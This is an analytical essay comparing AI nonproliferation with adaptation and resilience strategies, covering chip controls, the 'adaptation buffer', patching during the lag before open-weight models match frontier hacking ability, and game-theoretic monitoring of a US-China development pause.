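Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a prominent case for AI nonproliferation in 2025. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks the usual reasoning into steps, roughly these:

- Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
- The world has enough terrorists that some would try.
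- Present defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.
- Governments must therefore keep such models out of their hands.

The three authors propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI systems so that they don't help with attacks. This part of their strategy covers only terrorists and other rogue actors and has no end date. Toner accepts every step except the last.

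The last step works only if the barrier holds for as long as the capability stays dangerous, but in hacking, open-weight models have matched the best closed models within months.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Chip tracking already has this problem. A government can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but the few dozen chips needed to run Kimi K3 would be much harder to find. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes that safeguards fail here too, because nobody can enforce them on someone else's hardware.

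A government that insisted on a lasting barrier would need increasingly severe rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect such a government to need licences for new models and limits on open weights. They ask whether it would also restrict where researchers can work, and they want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go.

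Supporters can answer that imperfect controls still stop some people. Sytsma's framework implies that a control deters actors for whom the capability was barely worth pursuing, and many small groups are probably in that position. Delay is also more valuable when no good defence exists. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet, whereas software companies can fix a flaw within days. Controls would also stay effective for longer if China helped to maintain them, which it might, since it has its own reasons to fear a terrorist with an engineered disease.

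The proposal is therefore much weaker as a permanent American policy than as a temporary or joint one. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something temporary, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Toner supports limited delays too.

### Keeping a national lead

Some people support the less demanding aim of staying ahead of a rival. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must keep control over the direction of AI and not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

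Chip controls suit this aim better. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. But Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on the goal of the controls. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say whether a seven-month lag counts as success.

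The value of a few months' lead depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. If it doesn't, and the frontier keeps rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lead is about seven points. By the rough conversion from when the index launched, the leader's models can then do tasks about 2.6 times as long as the follower's can. That helps, but an army or a large company may need more than six months to reorganise around a new model, and by then the rival has a comparable one. In this case, the number of chips a country has and how quickly its institutions adopt AI probably matter more than the lead itself.

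If AI does speed up research, the same number of months can cover a much larger difference. In Gan's model, the takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, and research accelerates throughout. Gan's equations give these shares of the whole climb:

| Length of lead | Share covered at a steady pace | Share covered at the start of Gan's takeoff | Share covered at the end |
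|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 4% | 51% |
| 6 months | 33% | 10% | 71% |

When the leading country has made the full gain in capabilities, a country six months behind has made less than a third of it. This estimate depends on assumed speeds of progress, but a lead that looks trivial at the start could plausibly become very large.

The leader still has to do something useful with its lead. One option in Gan's model is to pause and work on safety. If both countries race, the simulated chance of a catastrophe is 80%, and a 12-month pause by the leader reduces it to 29%. But this assumes that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader builds a defence. If the follower's development continues, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%. These probabilities come from a very pessimistic scenario, in which unrestrained development by one country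 alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

A lead of months is also fragile because rivals could steal the weights or attack the leader's data centres. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond to any bid for dominance with such attacks, and would rely on the mutual threat of sabotage to deter those bids.

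### Using the delay to prepare

Toner's alternative is to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Written as a sum,

buffer = date when the capability is widely available − date of clear warning.

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability with limited controls, such as keeping new frontier models closed for a while, or by getting earlier warning of it. Some AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. If the lag is six months and the warning comes six months before the first dangerous model, defenders have a year to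 prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to sort the preparations. It traces harm through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three. The first column of examples below comes from the paper, and the second lists measures that Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, sorted by the same stages.

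| Kind of measure | Attack on infrastructure | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance (makes harmful use harder or riskier) | International justice agreements; better detection of intrusions | Screening DNA orders; tracking dangerous materials |
| Defence (stops the use from doing harm) | AI tools for defenders; sharing information about threats | Disease monitoring; stocks of protective equipment |
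| Remedy (limits the damage afterwards) | Backup systems; rapid repair; compensation | Fast production of vaccines and treatments |

Screening DNA orders is a kind of nonproliferation that controls a physical input instead of the AI. A model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A supplier can refuse to sell DNA, just as exporters refused to sell the equipment for making bomb material. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, and it doesn't weaken when models get cheaper. But one careless supplier can undo it, and a good model might help the attacker find that supplier. Hacking has no comparable input, since the attacker needs only a computer and a connection.

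The buffer may be too short. A government might bring in DNA screening within a year, but a universal flu vaccine or new computers for a power grid could take many years. Toner admits that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances". A new technique could also suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner also doubts that adaptation would do much against AI systems that themselves act against people.

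Supporters of nonproliferation can use all this to argue for longer delays. But a delay helps only if people use it to prepare, and they may put that off if they think nonproliferation will keep working. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single technical advance that made training cheap could do far more damage if people were unprepared.

### Resilience and openness

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they want policymakers to reject nonproliferation and build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They also think making powerful AI widely available can add to resilience, because it prevents a few companies or governments from controlling the technology.

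They argue, in part, that developers can't build a model that reliably refuses harmful work, because the harm often depends on what the user does with the answer. The best defences against fraudulent emails protect the people who receive them rather than restricting who can write them. Email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block dangerous sites, and employers train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

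They also argue that AI helps defenders, who can examine their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have been better than people at finding some flaws. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defence. If developers make models useless for finding flaws, defenders lose that help, while a determined attacker can train another model.

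A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) sorts the proposals into four groups: protecting democratic institutions, building the capacity to defend, steps that help however AI develops, and steps that assume people stay in control of it. Most of the proposals would be worthwhile even if capabilities spread more slowly than expected, an advantage over a plan that depends on a long lag.

The speed of spread also creates a different problem for this position. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, because organisations need time to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. They recognise that an attacker can skip these steps, but most defenders can't. A hospital has to test an update, find staff to install it and take equipment out of service. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it also leaves the hospital exposed for longer.

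Their later essay concedes much of this, accepting that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. It also explains that governments have neglected resilience because the work requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a company may take only an order from the president. Publishing a strong hacking model before that work is done gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and attackers can use it sooner.

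### Patching before the open models arrive

Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious software flaws and write working attacks, and open-weight models match it four to eight months later, a range that includes the lags AISI and Barry measured. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Suppose too that software companies get the closed model immediately and take two months to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. Their customers then install the fixes at different speeds. If half of the remaining machines get the fix every h months, the share still exposed when an open model arrives in month L is

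0.5^((L − 2)/h).

The installation times here are invented:

| Who installs the fix | Time for half to install it | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if it is 6 months | Exposed if it is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser users with automatic updates | 1 week | under 1% | almost none | almost none |
| Companies that test updates first | 2 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Hospitals with old equipment | 12 months | 89% | 79% | 71% |

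Doubling the lag from four to eight months barely helps browser users, since nearly all of them were already safe. It cuts the exposed share of companies by three-quarters but still leaves most hospitals exposed. Installing fixes twice as fast would help hospitals as much as lengthening the lag from four months to six, and no foreign developer would have to agree to it.

Developers' own delays have been shorter than this. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting flaws and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With a four-month lag, two extra weeks would reduce the companies' exposure from 50% to about 43%, and the hospitals' from 89% to 87%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations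 to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

Firefox is close to the best case for fixing software during the lag. Its maker, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to produce 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had early access to the model, skilled engineers and a product that updates itself, and few organisations have all three. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that frontier models can find and fix flaws in the time left, and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

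The formula also leaves out an important problem. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can compare the old code with the new and build an attack on anyone who hasn't updated. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect these users. That precaution made more sense when it took a skilled person a long time to build an attack from a fix.

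*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Within months an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's attacks, built from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, covered six releases and needed only one click from the victim.

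The lag therefore gives defenders one chance to fix old flaws before attackers get the same model. After that, each new fix starts a race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, and that race may last only days. Defenders with early access to the next frontier model should keep finding new flaws first, but each discovery means another update to install and another race.

So many critical flaws became public in October 2026, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also reads reports of overworked security staff as a sign that defenders were doing their job. The number of disclosures alone is a poor measure of harm, because many disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first.

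On this evidence, Toner's approach would most help organisations that can patch within months. The slowest organisations need someone else to install their updates, or need to disconnect equipment that nobody can update. They would gain little from a somewhat longer lag or from free access to a powerful model that they have no staff to use.

### Agreements between rivals

Two leading countries could try to gain time by agreeing to stop developing stronger models. Gan asks how long such an agreement could last if each country can cheat. In the example, both countries plan to stop making their models more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up in secret.

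That catch-up time shrinks while the models are frozen, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating at month 12 needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts at month 24 needs 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

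Gan then assigns each outcome a value for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and cheating successfully 3.2. A country that waits while the other cheats gets 0.6, so it would restart if it found out, and the cheater would end up with the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

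If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so if the available time halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring also costs each country 27 times m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from restraint over a race, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

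Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
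| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from borrowing, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Can't start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. Gan estimates that it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. In the example, that cut reduces the time needed to respond from 6.9 months to 5.4. Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can afford more of it. The 31.8 months in that case is close to the end of the planned pause, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before both countries restarted.

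The dates are illustrative because they depend on the values placed on survival and control, which Gan says no evidence guides, and on a chosen cost of monitoring. When Gan uses the scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The standard of deterrence is also lower than most governments would accept, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

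The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the beginning and gets ahead, but the leader restarts as planned and still finishes the takeoff first. If only finishing first counts, the follower gains little by cheating, and the time it needs to overtake the leader matters less.

Gan's result is still useful because growing compute shortens the response time in every version of the example that starts with any. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. No agreement in the table lasts nearly that long, so a plan like this would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to keep the response time from shrinking so quickly.

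The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to China. If Chinese developers do more of their own research than Gan's main example assumes, the same six-month lag gives the United States much less warning. Measured lags don't show how much of their own research Chinese developers do, so American negotiators would be unwise to count on 12 months of warning.

A limit on new chips would address the cause directly. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stay constant throughout the pause if neither country's compute grew. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what researchers are working on, but both countries would have to give up chips they also want for ordinary business.
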